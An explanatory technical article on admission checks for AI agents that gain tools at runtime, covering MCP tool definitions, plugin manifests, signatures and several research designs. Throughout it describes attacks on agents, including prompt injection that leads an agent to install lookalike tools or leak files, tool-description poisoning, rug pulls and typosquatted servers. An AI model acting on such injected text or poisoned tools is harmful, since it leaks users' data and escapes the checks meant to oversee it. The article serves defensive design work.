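# Admission control for AI agents that add tools and plugins at runtime

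## How an agent gains a tool while running, and where the check sits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by acting on other software, such as by searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. The harness carries out the calls that the model writes and returns the results. Many harnesses can add tools to the list while the agent is running. Admission control is the check, made before a new tool is added, that determines whether it may join the list.

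Tools reach agents in different forms. A plugin is an installable package that adds one or more tools or behaviours. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to do one kind of task, such as preparing a spreadsheet. Other tools stay on a separate server, and agents discover and call them through a widely used standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the MCP documentation (2026), the "host" is the AI application and the "server" is the program that offers tools. A server can run on the user's machine or on another company's computers. In the second case, the harness never holds the tool's code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to act, cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February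 2026.

### Three routes onto the tool list

An agent can gain a tool from a server it is already connected to. Under MCP, the host requests each server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The host combines these lists into one registry that the model sees. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time, but not to differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request on the same connection. When the set changes, the server can notify subscribed clients, and the host then refreshes its registry and updates the tools the model can call. A tool can therefore appear in the middle of a conversation without anyone at the user's end installing or connecting anything.

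An agent can also gain a tool from a package. A person installs a plugin or a skill, or the agent does so itself with a command, and the code then usually runs on the agent's own machine. The code can reach anything there that the machine's owner has not blocked, and the owner may have blocked very little. Surapani and colleagues cite research by Bühler and others in which MCP servers frequently ran with broad access to their host. Skills also contain written instructions that act directly on the model, so a check that inspects only the code will miss harmful instructions.

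An agent can also write the tool itself. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing robots and other agents that act in the physical world, mentions an earlier system, Code as Policies, that generates robot control code directly from language instructions. A harness could go a short step further by saving the program, naming it and offering it to the model again later. Such a tool has no outside author to question and no publisher to vouch for it. The model wrote it, and may have taken the idea from a web page it read a minute earlier.

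### Why a changing list needs its own check

When developers fix the tool list at build time, a reviewer can read the whole list, decide which credentials the agent needs and approve the combination. Agents already make this kind of review difficult. In conventional distributed systems, code fixes in advance which component calls which, whereas an agent decides what to do at runtime, based on text that mixes instructions with outside material (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). If the agent can also add tools at runtime, even the set of available functions is not fixed in advance.

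Surapani and colleagues describe a slow form of the problem, which they call tool-set drift. An organisation approves an agent to read a calendar. Later the agent gains access to email, files or payments, or a tool server rewrites its descriptions. The agent can now do more without the code deployment that would ordinarily trigger a review. They recommend requiring a fresh approval or a narrower scope whenever a tool is added or its schema changes.

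In the fast form, an agent modifies itself. Surapani and colleagues include in this category agents that install plugins, register new MCP servers, edit their own system prompts, start sub-agents that appear in no inventory, or load newly trained versions of a model. In each case, somebody granted authority to one configuration, but a different one may make the next call. A coding agent that installs an arbitrary package can do whatever the package can do. A browser agent that adds an extension may gain access to the cookies that keep its user logged in to other sites.

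Prompt injection makes this worse. An attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. An ordinary injection causes an unauthorised action, but one that gets the agent to add a tool also expands what the agent can do for the rest of the session, so any later mistake or attack can involve that tool as well. This is probably the best reason to check tools when they are added rather than relying only on checks at each use.

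Surapani and colleagues suggest research directions here rather than a finished remedy. One is to tie the agent's credentials cryptographically to its current configuration, which comprises a hash of the system prompt, the model's identifier, a digest of the tool inventory and the state of the agent's memory. Any change would void the credentials and require a new authorisation. This is modelled on measured boot, in which a computer records a fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts. Memory is harder to handle this way than the tool inventory. It changes at almost every step, so a literal hash of it would void the credentials constantly, and anything looser requires somebody to decide which changes matter. Surapani and colleagues also suggest requiring new authorisation only when the agent's capabilities change significantly, which comes close to an admission check. They leave open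 whether agents should extend themselves at all outside a controlled sandbox.

### Build, publish, admit, call

An office agent might add an exporter plugin to send out project reports. According to its manifest, the file that carries its declaration, the plugin reads one project folder, posts to one named host and needs at most 300 MB of memory. Somebody could check the plugin at four points between its writing and its first export, and different facts are available at each.

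At build time, the author can test the source code but does not know which agents will load the plugin, what else those agents can reach, or how big other people's project folders are. Publication fixes a version and a manifest, so a marketplace or an outside reviewer can examine the same files as everyone else and sign a statement about them, but they still do not know which agent will load the plugin. At admission, the harness can for the first time compare the plugin's requests with the folders this agent may read, the hosts it may contact, and the memory still free. It cannot yet check an actual use of the plugin, because the file names, the report, and whatever the agent has read in the meantime are available only at the call.

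Some routes don't follow this sequence exactly. An agent that writes its own exporter can call it seconds after building it, without publishing it first. If the exporter runs on a remote server, the server's operator can rebuild it after admission without changing its name or schema.

MCP does not supply the admission step. In an April 2026 post about its Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft observes that tool definitions go directly to the model, that anyone can host a tool server, and that the protocol has no built-in point for a policy check before a call runs. Whoever builds the harness has to add both the admission check and the per-call check. The admission check belongs between the server's reply and the registry that the model sees, because the model reads each tool's description and a hostile server can hide instructions there, an attack known as tool poisoning. The attack can work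 even if the poisoned tool never runs, since reading the description can be enough to make the model misuse another, trusted tool. Microsoft's toolkit therefore scans definitions before the agent sees them and evaluates each call separately. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) puts the admission check in the same place in an untested design. A privileged step ties each newly found tool to permission scopes, controls on its use and audit rules before the agent may call it.

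### The admission check and its neighbours

Three other controls bear on the same plugin, and writers on agent security do not always keep them apart from admission.

| Control | When it acts | What it examines | A question it can answer about the exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static verification | Before the code runs | The code | Can any path through the program open a file outside the folder? |
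| Admission check | Before first use | The declaration, the agent's permissions, the free budget | Do this folder, this host and 300 MB fit what the agent may hand over? |
| Per-call check | Before each use | The arguments and the circumstances | May this report go out now? |
| Confinement | While the code runs | The operations it attempts | Is the process trying to reach some other host? |

An admission check that uses only the declaration can establish that the exporter's stated needs fit the agent's permissions. It doesn't examine behaviour, so settling whether the real needs match the stated ones takes static verification, confinement or trust in the author.

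Admitting a tool does not settle whether each use of it is allowed. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a tool's availability, whether the agent can invoke it, from authorisation, what the agent may do with it. In Sharma and Shah's design, every call to an admitted tool still goes through input validation, policy, risk and budget checks, and then a sandbox. The sandbox is needed because a per-call check examines only the agent's request, and once the exporter is running, its code may open a second network connection that isn't in that request. Zhou and Zhang note that confinement covers execution paths that call-level checks may miss.

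An admission check can do more than answer yes or no. In the system that Qin and colleagues propose, the admission module looks at the tool's manifest, the current policies and the setting in which the agent is working. It asks whether the capability exists, whether the operator has registered it for this setting, whether it has the permissions it needs and whether the governing rules allow it. The module then returns one of four results, which apply to the exporter as follows:

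- **Accept.** The folder and the host lie within the agent's permissions and 300 MB are free, so the plugin goes forward.
- **Reject.** The organisation forbids sending project files to that host.
- **Defer.** Everything fits except the memory, because another job is using it. The same request may succeed in ten minutes.
- **Escalate.** The host is new and no rule covers it, so a person decides.

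Qin and colleagues make this decision each time the agent requests a capability, not once per tool, and in one formula they reduce it to yes or no. The four results carry over easily to a single decision made before a tool's first use. In Qin and colleagues' design, acceptance only lets a request proceed to a policy check on the particular action, which can allow, modify, deny or escalate it.

Escalating to a person helps only if the question gives them enough information to decide. Surapani and colleagues warn that a bare "allow this action?" prompt recreates the original problem at the human level, because people cannot see what authority they are lending. A useful question about the exporter would show the folder, the host and what prompted the agent to ask for the plugin. Harnesses may also use the tool's own labels to decide whether to ask anyone. A March post on the Model Context Protocol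 (2026) blog describes automatic approval for a tool marked read-only if it comes from a trusted server.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their admission and policy checks, assuming the system has exactly one channel from the agent to the machinery that acts. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, their framework intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. Their logs show no request that skipped the checks, so the other 3.8 per cent presumably passed them. Many software agents have more than one such channel. For example, a coding agent with command-line access can install a package and run it from there without changing the tool list, so an admission check that guards only the list will not detect it.

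### The threat model

A threat model states what may go wrong and which parts are assumed to work. Sharma and Shah place the policy engine, permission validation, sandbox controls and audit records inside the trusted base, the set of components that must function correctly for any guarantee to hold. The language model is outside it, so an agent may request a tool but may not admit one. Surapani and colleagues assume that models are not malicious but are unreliable judges of authority, so a system should treat their output as an input to the decision. They exclude tampering with a model's weights and compromised hardware from their threat model, except where these directly affect permissions at runtime.

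Some evidence supports keeping the decision away from the model. Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against a setup that relied only on written safety instructions, and reports policy violations in 26.67 per cent of cases. The test was small and Microsoft is promoting its own alternative, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Four kinds of problem matter for admission. The mildest is a careless author, who makes a false declaration without meaning to. For example, the exporter's developer may have measured its memory use on a small folder, when it needs 900 MB on a large project. Or a library inside the exporter may send crash reports to a host that the manifest omits.

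A malicious author deliberately writes the same modest manifest for code that also copies the user's saved passwords. Such an author knows what the check looks for and will declare whatever passes it. The tool's name can also be deceptive. Microsoft's list of supply-chain attacks on MCP includes tool servers whose names differ from a familiar one by a typo.

A tool can also change after approval. Suppose the exporter did what it claimed when the harness admitted it. Someone could later take over the developer's account and ship a new version, or the operator of a remote server could change the code behind an unchanged definition. The original approval would then apply to code that nobody has examined.

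Lastly, text that the model reads may mislead it. An instruction planted in a shared document might lead the agent to install a lookalike exporter, and an admission check has a fair chance of stopping that. The check is much less likely to help if the instruction is to send out a confidential file from the project folder using the genuine exporter, which has already been admitted. The plugin reads the folder it declared, posts to the host it declared and stays under 300 MB, so its manifest is accurate even though it leaks the file.

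## What a tool declares about itself

An accurate manifest did not stop the exporter from leaking a file, but when a harness decides whether to admit a tool, the declaration is often all it has. A fuller manifest for the exporter, in an invented format, might read:

```yaml
name: project-exporter
version: 1.4.0
input:
  report: text, required
effects: [read-files, network]
permissions:
  read: /projects/alder
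  post: reports.example.com
requires: [pdf-converter]
memory: 300 MB
```

The name and version identify the plugin, so that a later approval or withdrawal can refer to the same one. The input entry gives the type of each argument, which lets the harness reject a malformed call before it reaches the plugin. The effects, or footprint, are the kinds of operation the plugin says it uses, and the permissions narrow these to particular objects. An organisation that bans all network use for some agents needs to check only the footprint, while one that allows a few approved hosts needs to check the permissions as well. The "requires" line names something that must already be present, in this case another plugin that converts documents to PDF. The harness has to weigh the memory figure against what other tools are using.

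Sharma and Shah propose a longer entry in their design's tool registry. In addition to a name, version, input schema, side effects and required permissions, it has rate limits, conditions to test before and after a call, expected outputs, and the audit records each call must leave. It has no field for dependencies. Some of these fields look more like an operator's rules than an author's statements, since few organisations would let a plugin's developer decide how much of the plugin's activity to log.

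### What an MCP tool definition carries

An MCP tool definition contains much less. The current revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026, and *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) still described it as the latest in September. According to the specification's page on tools, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a definition has a name, description and input schema, and can add a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about behaviour. The page lists no field for a version, permissions, dependencies or memory. If the exporter were an MCP tool, its folder and host might appear only in the description, as prose for the model to read.

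A server can add private fields under the general-purpose `_meta` key. The March post on the Model Context Protocol blog suggests this for organisations that run both the server and the client. Off-the-shelf clients ignore keys they don't recognise, so the developer of a public tool cannot rely on them to read its memory needs from `_meta`.

A tool's name should be unique within one server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, so the specification advises clients to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix for the server. It also warns against using the server's own stated name as that prefix, because two servers may have the same name. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol library for Python describes a server's stated identity as self-reported and unverified, suitable for display, logging and debugging but never for security.

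The input schema is the most precise part of the definition. Authors write it in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the structure of data, and can make it strict or loose. The exporter's schema could require exactly one text field called `report` and forbid everything else, or it could accept any object. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July revision lets schemas use every feature of JSON Schema's 2020-12 version and sets resource limits for schemas built by combining others. A checker therefore has to treat the schema as untrusted input.

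The specification does require one check on the declaration alone. A server can mark an input to be copied into the web request's header, so that network equipment can route the call without reading the request's body. If the marking breaks certain rules, such as by using the same header name twice, a client connecting over HTTP must leave that tool off its list and keep the others. This check covers only formatting, and the specification requires no comparable check on a tool's effects.

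### Behaviour annotations

MCP has four optional yes-or-no annotations for a tool's effects: whether it only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether it deals with an open-ended set of outside parties. Accurate annotations for an exporter would mark it as changing things (because it creates a copy on another machine), destroying nothing, and reaching outside. They would roughly describe its footprint but leave out the folder and the host.

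If a server omits the annotations, the client should assume the least safe value for all four. The client must treat any annotations it receives as untrusted unless it trusts the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the documentation of the C# library, states that clients should never make decisions about using a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server, and that even the display title may misdescribe the tool.

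The annotations' designers argued about whether annotations were useful if clients could not trust them. According to the March Model Context Protocol post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it knew it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers eventually compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

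Hosmer's position is hard to dispute. The defaults are already the most cautious settings, so an annotation can only reduce a client's precautions. A dishonest server has good reason to supply such an annotation, so a cautious client would treat an untrusted server's annotations as if they were missing. Much then depends on which servers count as trusted. According to the March post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, so a user who installs a lookalike exporter also vouches for its annotations.

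Even accurate annotations are limited, because each describes one tool and the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The exporter supplies the first and third, and adding a web-search tool supplies the second without changing either tool's annotations.

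Five proposals for new annotations were open in March, and the post offers a useful test for such proposals. An annotation that is valuable only when it is true is a contract and belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. By that test, most of the exporter's manifest consists of contracts.

### A type declaration is not a contract

Pelov (2026) makes a similar complaint about the type information in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, an individual draft submitted in July to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft deliberately proposes no mechanism. It defines a declaration as machine-readable information that a provider publishes about a tool's interface. A contract adds a stable identity for that interface, a defined relationship between what it states and how the tool behaves, and defined consequences when the two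 differ. Pelov finds that MCP supplies the declaration but not what a contract adds.

Nothing marks a tool definition as complete. An exporter that accepts any object and declares no output schema conforms to the specification as fully as one with strict input and output schemas. When the output schema is missing, a client cannot tell whether the tool has no structured output or the author left it unspecified. A policy engine must therefore assume the looser case for every tool and use a language model to interpret the call, so two such engines can reach different conclusions about the same call.

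Conformance is also self-certified. The tool's provider writes the schemas that describe its behaviour, and no third party attests that the tool behaves as declared. The specification advises clients to check results against the output schema but does not require it.

The third gap is that the exporter's definition carries no version number or digest (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). If a reviewer approves the schema on Monday, nothing in the definition shows whether Tuesday's call uses the version the reviewer saw. A harness can compute its own digest, but that would not reveal changes to the code behind an unchanged definition.

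The last problem is how tools report errors. If the exporter fails halfway through an upload, it returns a text message with an error flag. According to the specification, the text is meant for the model. No standard field indicates whether part of the report has already been sent or whether a retry is safe. An attacker may also be able to influence the text.

Pelov wrote less than a month before the July revision and used the previous revision, from November 2025. The July revision leaves all four gaps open. It adds a field that sets how long clients may reuse a tool list (five minutes in the specification's example), but the field does not identify what anyone approved.

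In the draft, Pelov asks whether protocols should offer a class of "bounded" tools, which would commit to complete schemas for their inputs, outputs and errors. A program could then decide, without interpretation, whether a call or a result conforms. Open-ended tools such as web search would stay as they are. Pelov reports building a prototype, which he offers only as evidence that the idea is feasible. A bounded exporter would be easier to authorise and audit, but it could still copy passwords while returning results that match its schema. Pelov says that boundedness is a property of the declared interface, not of the system behind it.

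### FreeForm Harness: a fuller descriptor

*FreeForm Harness* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes much more use of declarations. It is an Android harness, built at Alibaba's mapping business, Amap, and anyone can write plugins for it. If its marketplace has no suitable plugin, a coding agent on the web writes one, and the phone puts it through the same admission process as any other. Everything outside a small fixed core is a plugin, but some roles, such as the single source of location data, must always be filled.

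Plugins in this system interact in three ways. A plugin can offer a service, which others call by a fixed name. It can open a hook, a named point in its work where others may attach code of their own. It can also emit events, announcements that other plugins may wait for. The descriptor has nine fields, most of them about these interactions:

| Field | What it states | What the exporter might declare |
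|---|---|---|
| Required services | What the plugin cannot work without | `pdf-converter` |
| Optional services | What it uses if present, each with a declared fallback | `image-shrinker`; otherwise send full-size images |
| Provided services | What it offers to other plugins | `report-export` |
| Owned hooks | Points it opens to others | `before-upload` |
| Observed hooks | Points where it watches another plugin's work | None |
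| Wrapped hooks | Points where its code runs around another plugin's and may cut it short | None |
| Event prefixes | How the names of its events begin | `export.` |
| Configuration type | The settings it accepts | A folder and a host |
| Activation policy | Whether it starts at once, when needed, or on certain events | On events beginning `report.ready` |

The exporter's host is only a setting here. The 300 MB the exporter needs can't be declared, because none of the nine fields is for recording how much of a resource a plugin requires.

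Before any plugin code runs, the harness compares the descriptors and applies four rules:

- A hook has at most one owner.
- No plugin may observe or wrap a hook that has no owner.
- A service has at most one provider.
- A plugin that waits for events may name only events that some plugin is allowed to emit.

If another author's plugin also provides `report-export`, the harness finds the clash by comparing two lists, without knowing how either plugin works. It handles a missing dependency in much the same way. If nothing provides `pdf-converter`, the harness suspends the exporter until something does, instead of letting it fail mid-job.

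A further rule covers plugins that come in several configurations. The general program is a class, and each configured use of it is an instance. An exporter class might require a PDF converter and a mail service, while the instance that posts the weekly report needs only the converter. An instance may ask for less than its class but never for more. Writing *R* for required services and *O* for optional ones, the harness accepts an instance *i* of a class *c* only if

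*R*(*i*) ⊆ *R*(*c*) and *O*(*i*) ⊆ *O*(*c*),

and only if the instance's activation policy is at least as specific as the class's. Starting on named events counts as more specific than starting when needed, which in turn counts as more specific than starting at once. A review of the class therefore puts a ceiling on the services that any instance can request. The rule does not mention hooks or provided services, which an instance presumably takes from its class unchanged.

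The harness can compare the sets without running anything. But under the rule, an instance may drop a required service only if its configuration never leads the program to call that service. No descriptor can establish this behaviour, so Zhang and colleagues check it with a trial run in a sandbox.

### What the harness can confirm without running the tool

These checks compare one declaration with another or with the harness's own records. If two descriptors claim the same service, they conflict, whatever the code does. A clean result is weaker evidence, because two plugins with compatible declarations may still collide over something that neither declared, such as a temporary file that both overwrite. For the exporter's original manifest, the line falls as follows:

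| Entry | What the harness can confirm | What remains a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | No tool on the list already uses this name | The code is the release that the name suggests |
| Input | The schema is well formed | The plugin copes with every input that the schema allows |
| Effects and permissions | Each permission belongs to a declared kind of effect | The plugin touches nothing else |
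| Dependencies | Something on the list provides `pdf-converter` | The exporter needs nothing more |
| Memory | 300 MB is free | The exporter stays below 300 MB |

A harness can enforce some of the claims by giving a plugin access only to what it declared. FreeForm Harness does this for settings-only plugins and sandboxed scripts. Their interactions pass through the descriptor, so a script cannot call a service it did not declare. The script may still misuse a service it declared.

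### Static checks, trial and acceptance

Every new plugin in FreeForm Harness goes through what Zhang and colleagues call an admission ladder. The harness first runs the static checks on the declaration, then tries the plugin out in a way that depends on its type, and finally asks the user to accept or refuse the result. The phone also checks the creator's signature before loading anything, and makes the final decision itself even when the plugin comes from the marketplace.

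Plugins made of settings or sandboxed scripts go through the whole process on the phone, where the user sees a preview before the harness admits them. A native package, which contains ordinary Android code, must first pass tests on disposable Android systems in the cloud. The phone then installs it for a limited period and removes it if the user refuses it or lets the deadline pass. The user must confirm before installing a package that would replace an existing one, because a later rollback could not restore the old version.

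The user's part matters because the automated steps show only that a plugin follows the contract and ran safely in the trial, not that it does what the user wanted.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a single phone model, the Xiaomi 14 Pro. The harness rejected all 14 malformed plugins before they started and admitted all four well-formed ones used for comparison. It also refused six attempts by plugins to go beyond what they had declared. In ten trials that removed a required service, the harness suspended the dependent plugin without a crash. Ten interrupted installations rolled back cleanly. The researchers then disabled the mechanisms that reconnect plugins after a replacement and clean up after a removal. With these disabled, 17 of 20 trials failed, 14 of them because a plugin was still using an outdated connection.

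A larger test used 50 everyday requests, adapted from anonymised user requests and public automation recipes. FreeForm Harness fulfilled 44 of them, 17 with plugins from the marketplace and 27 with new plugins written by the coding agent. The other six ended before the agent wrote a plugin, because the phone lacked a needed capability, the harness lacked a required platform declaration, or the request called for a refusal on principle. A simpler automation system built on "when this happens, do that" recipes fulfilled 17 of the 50. The researchers also repeated ten of the requests that had needed a new plugin five times each, and 46 of those 50 runs ended with a working, admitted plugin.

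Four of the commissioned plugins passed every machine check but failed at the preview because they did not do what the request called for. The coding agent revised each one once, and the harness then admitted it. Without the preview, all four would have gone into use unrevised. The coding agent had no reason to deceive anyone, but neither the declarations nor the automated trial caught its failures.

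The guarantees add little overhead. Installation took about 178 milliseconds, and the full system used 4.1 per cent of the battery over eight hours, compared with 3.5 per cent for a version without the protections. The researchers ran no study with hostile publishers and tested only 14 malformed plugins and six over-reach attempts, so it is unknown how well the guarantees would withstand an attacker. The results are good evidence that the prototype applies its own rules, but little evidence of how it would handle a well-formed descriptor written to mislead.

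### The exception for native code

The most valuable guarantee, that a plugin can use only what it declared, does not cover native packages. The harness does not mediate everything native code does, so leaving a service out of the descriptor may not stop the code from reaching the same data another way. Zhang and colleagues say that for native packages the harness relies instead on the package's origin, the admission process, the cloud tests and the containment of crashes. Containing crashes protects the harness from a plugin that breaks, but does not stop one that copies the user's contacts without crashing. The cloud tests show only what the code does during testing. Only one of the 27 commissioned plugins was native, so the researchers claim no more than that native plugins are feasible.

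This exception may be tolerable on a phone with mostly scripted plugins. It matters far more for agents on laptops and servers, where a plugin is often an ordinary package that runs outside any such runtime. If the exporter is such a package, a harness can still use its descriptor to detect a second provider of `report-export` or a missing `pdf-converter`, but the descriptor will not restrict the exporter to `/projects/alder`.

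## Who vouches for the declaration, and what happens when it changes

A descriptor cannot confine an ordinary package, so the harness has to rely partly on whoever wrote it. The harness can at least find out who that was and whether anyone has changed the plugin or its manifest since. Most software distribution already does this, using methods older than AI agents.

### Hashes, signatures and trust roots

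A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash or digest, which MCP tool definitions lack. Changing one character of the exporter's code produces a completely different hash, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The harness can store the hash of the exporter that a reviewer approved, recompute the hash later, and refuse any file that doesn't match, which developers call pinning.

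A hash identifies the file but not its author. To establish authorship, the publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and uses it to sign the code and the manifest. Anyone who has the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. If someone later edits the manifest's memory figure, the check fails.

An attacker can also create a key pair and claim that it belongs to the exporter's developer. The harness therefore needs a trust root, a list of public keys that its operator obtained reliably and chose to accept. The trust root is part of the trusted base because anyone who can add a key to it can vouch for anything.

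If a harness pins a file's hash, it rejects every new version, including security fixes, until somebody approves the new hash. Pinning the publisher's key instead lets it accept anything the publisher signs. Many developers pin only a version number, which is weaker than a hash because it relies on the package host never to replace the files behind that number.

Some package hosts also offer provenance, a signed record of the source code and the build service that produced a release. A harness can use this record to reject an exporter that somebody built on a personal laptop and uploaded by hand.

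These methods establish who published the exporter, how they built it and whether its bytes have changed, but not what the code does. A developer can sign a plugin that copies saved passwords, and the signature will still be valid.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) applies signatures to MCP servers. Metere's company makes an agent platform, Enclawed, and he wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Connecting in the usual way would have given the model every tool those servers offered, including any that could delete mail.

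In Metere's design, a server publishes a short signed document at a standard address on its own site. For a remote version of the exporter, it might read:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "com.example.exporter",
  "publisher": "example-corp",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["exporter.example.com"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-corp-2026",
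  "signature": "(signature over the other fields)"
}
```

The clearance is the level of sensitive data the server may handle. The default scale starts at public (rank 0), followed by internal, confidential, restricted and two higher levels. Each entry in the harness's trust root contains a public key, the clearance levels it may be used to vouch for and, optionally, an expiry date.

Before using the server, the harness works through these checks and refuses at the first failure:

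1. It fetches the document from the server's address. A network error counts as a failure.
2. It parses the document and rejects it if it is malformed.
3. It checks that the capabilities include `mcp-server`. Enclawed's plugins use the same signed format, so without this check somebody could present a plugin's manifest as a server's.
4. It checks that the document names a signer and has a signature.
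5. It looks for the signer's key in the trust root.
6. It checks that the key has not expired.
7. It checks that the trust root allows this key to vouch for the claimed level, which is confidential here.
8. It verifies the signature. The signer and the harness both put the fields into one fixed order first, so that they work on identical bytes.
9. It compares the server's level with the level that the task requires.
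10. If the document lists hosts, it checks that the server's address is among them.

If a server passes, the harness admits it and records the decision in a tamper-evident log. Because a server must pass every check, the order of the checks mainly affects how early the harness can stop and which reason it reports, although Metere describes the order as relevant to security.

The central condition is short. Let *s* be the level that the server claims, *k* the key that signed the claim, *r* the level that the task requires, and *A*(*k*) the set of levels that the trust root allows *k* to vouch for. The harness admits the server only if the signature is valid and

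*s* ∈ *A*(*k*) and rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*).

The server's operator chooses *s* and may choose *k*, but *A* is stored on the harness's side, so a server cannot promote itself. Suppose a task requires "confidential" and the exporter's signed document contains "internal". If the operator edits that word, the signature no longer matches the text. If the operator signs a new document with a recognised key, the signature is valid, but the harness still rejects the document unless the trust root authorises that key for "confidential". The harness also rejects a document signed with a newly created key, because that key isn't in the trust root.

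A server that copies a better-trusted server's document fails at step 10 if that document lists its hosts. The list is optional, and a copied document without one would pass all ten steps. Metere then relies on the encrypted connection to establish which server is at the other end.

Even after admitting a server, the harness accepts only tools whose exact names are on its list for that server and refuses any others the server advertises. It also repeats the server check at every call. Strict mode blocks servers that fail the check, while permissive mode issues a warning and the harness determines whether to continue.

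Google publishes no such document, so the ten steps never run in the case that prompted the work. Enclawed instead uses a plugin that it has signed locally, and the list of tool names provides most of the protection. The same applies to other public servers until they adopt the format. Metere wants MCP's maintainers to standardise the format, and he supplies 11 test cases that any implementation must decide correctly.

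Metere reports that the software passes all 48 of its own tests, 20 of which are adversarial. In a larger run, a language model generated 27,025 distinct tool names intended to get past the list and 14,378 distinct forged documents, and the harness rejected every one. These totals are weak evidence about the design, because an exact comparison rejects any name that isn't on the list and a model without a private key cannot produce a valid signature. Only a programming error could have let anything through. The adversarial tests did find one such error in an earlier version, which did not properly tie a document to the server presenting it. In a live test with Gmail, the harness forwarded a permitted call to Google and blocked a forbidden one before it left the machine.

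A stolen key is harder to deal with because the documents have no expiry date of their own and the harness cannot check online whether a key's owner has revoked it. The strict mode also locks the trust root at startup, so removing a stolen key presumably requires a restart.

### When a tool changes after approval

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a tool that fetches a new desktop wallpaper every day. Weeks after a user approves it, its provider, or someone who has broken into the provider's server, changes it to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The name and version stay the same, so nothing prompts the user to review the tool again. Writers on MCP security call this a rug pull.

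*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists rug pulls among 38 threats to MCP. It groups them with threats that exist because the protocol requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or content, and clients trust a web address or a local path. Metere describes servers that present a harmless input schema on connection and alter it even before the first call. His checks do not detect this because the server's identity is still genuine. He leaves detection to a separate monitor that compares each tool with its first recorded definition.

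ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, makes changes to a definition visible. The provider signs the whole definition, including the description, schemas, version number and required permissions, and must issue a new signed version whenever any of it changes. The client stores the version and hash that the user approved. If the user has approved version 1.4.0 of the exporter, the client then behaves as follows:

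| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Rejects it |
| Version 1.4.0 with the same hash | Keeps the existing approval |
| Version 1.4.0 with a different hash | Logs tampering and asks the user again |
| Version 1.5.0 | Asks the user to approve the new version |
| Version 1.3.0 | Logs a warning and applies the operator's policy |

Two of these responses look too lenient. An honest provider has no reason to publish different content under an old version number, so a cautious client would refuse it rather than ask. Accepting version 1.3.0 could bring back a security flaw that a later version fixed. The published pseudocode has only a comment in place of a policy on older versions, so as written it records the older version as approved.

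In an extended form of ETDI, a central identity provider issues each tool a token tied to its version and permissions. The provider can also revoke the token, so operators can respond to a stolen credential in a way that Metere's design does not yet support.

Re-approval also depends on how people respond to the prompts. Someone who sees one for every minor release will probably stop reading them. A malicious provider can leave the permissions unchanged and describe the new version as a bug fix. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge having to balance security against usability. They have published a working demonstration but no measurements, so how users would respond is unknown.

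Under ETDI, a remote server's operator can still change the code behind an unchanged definition, which is the larger gap. The exporter's operator could start keeping a copy of every report, and the old signature would still be valid. The harness can hash the code and notice the change only if the exporter runs on the user's machine. ETDI also wouldn't catch the wallpaper tool if its provider didn't change the definition.

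Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by letting a definition include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. A change to the contract would then force a new version. But a server could start keeping copies of reports without changing its requests or replies, so the hash would stay the same. The provider also supplies the hash, so a dishonest provider can leave the old one in place when the contract changes.

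### What the MCP Registry checks

A harness that has never encountered the exporter's publisher may look for the plugin in a registry. Model Context Protocol (2025) launched the official MCP Registry as a preview in September 2025, and it is still in preview according to its current documentation. The registry stores metadata about public servers but not their code, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. An entry gives a server's name, where to find it and how to start it.

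The registry ties each name to an account or a domain. A publisher who wants a name beginning `io.github.alice/` must log in to GitHub as alice or publish from an automated job in one of her repositories. A publisher who wants a name beginning `com.example/` must prove control of example.com through a DNS record or a file on the website. The project's README on pkg.go.dev lists these options.

The registry also checks that the package belongs to the person listing it. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* explains the method for each package host. A package on npm, the main host for JavaScript code, must include the server's registry name in its settings file. PyPI and NuGet packages must include it in their README, and Docker images in a label. So someone who cannot edit the exporter's package cannot list it under a name of their own.

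These checks stop some impersonation, but not lookalikes. An attacker can register a GitHub account one letter away from alice's, and will pass because they own that account.

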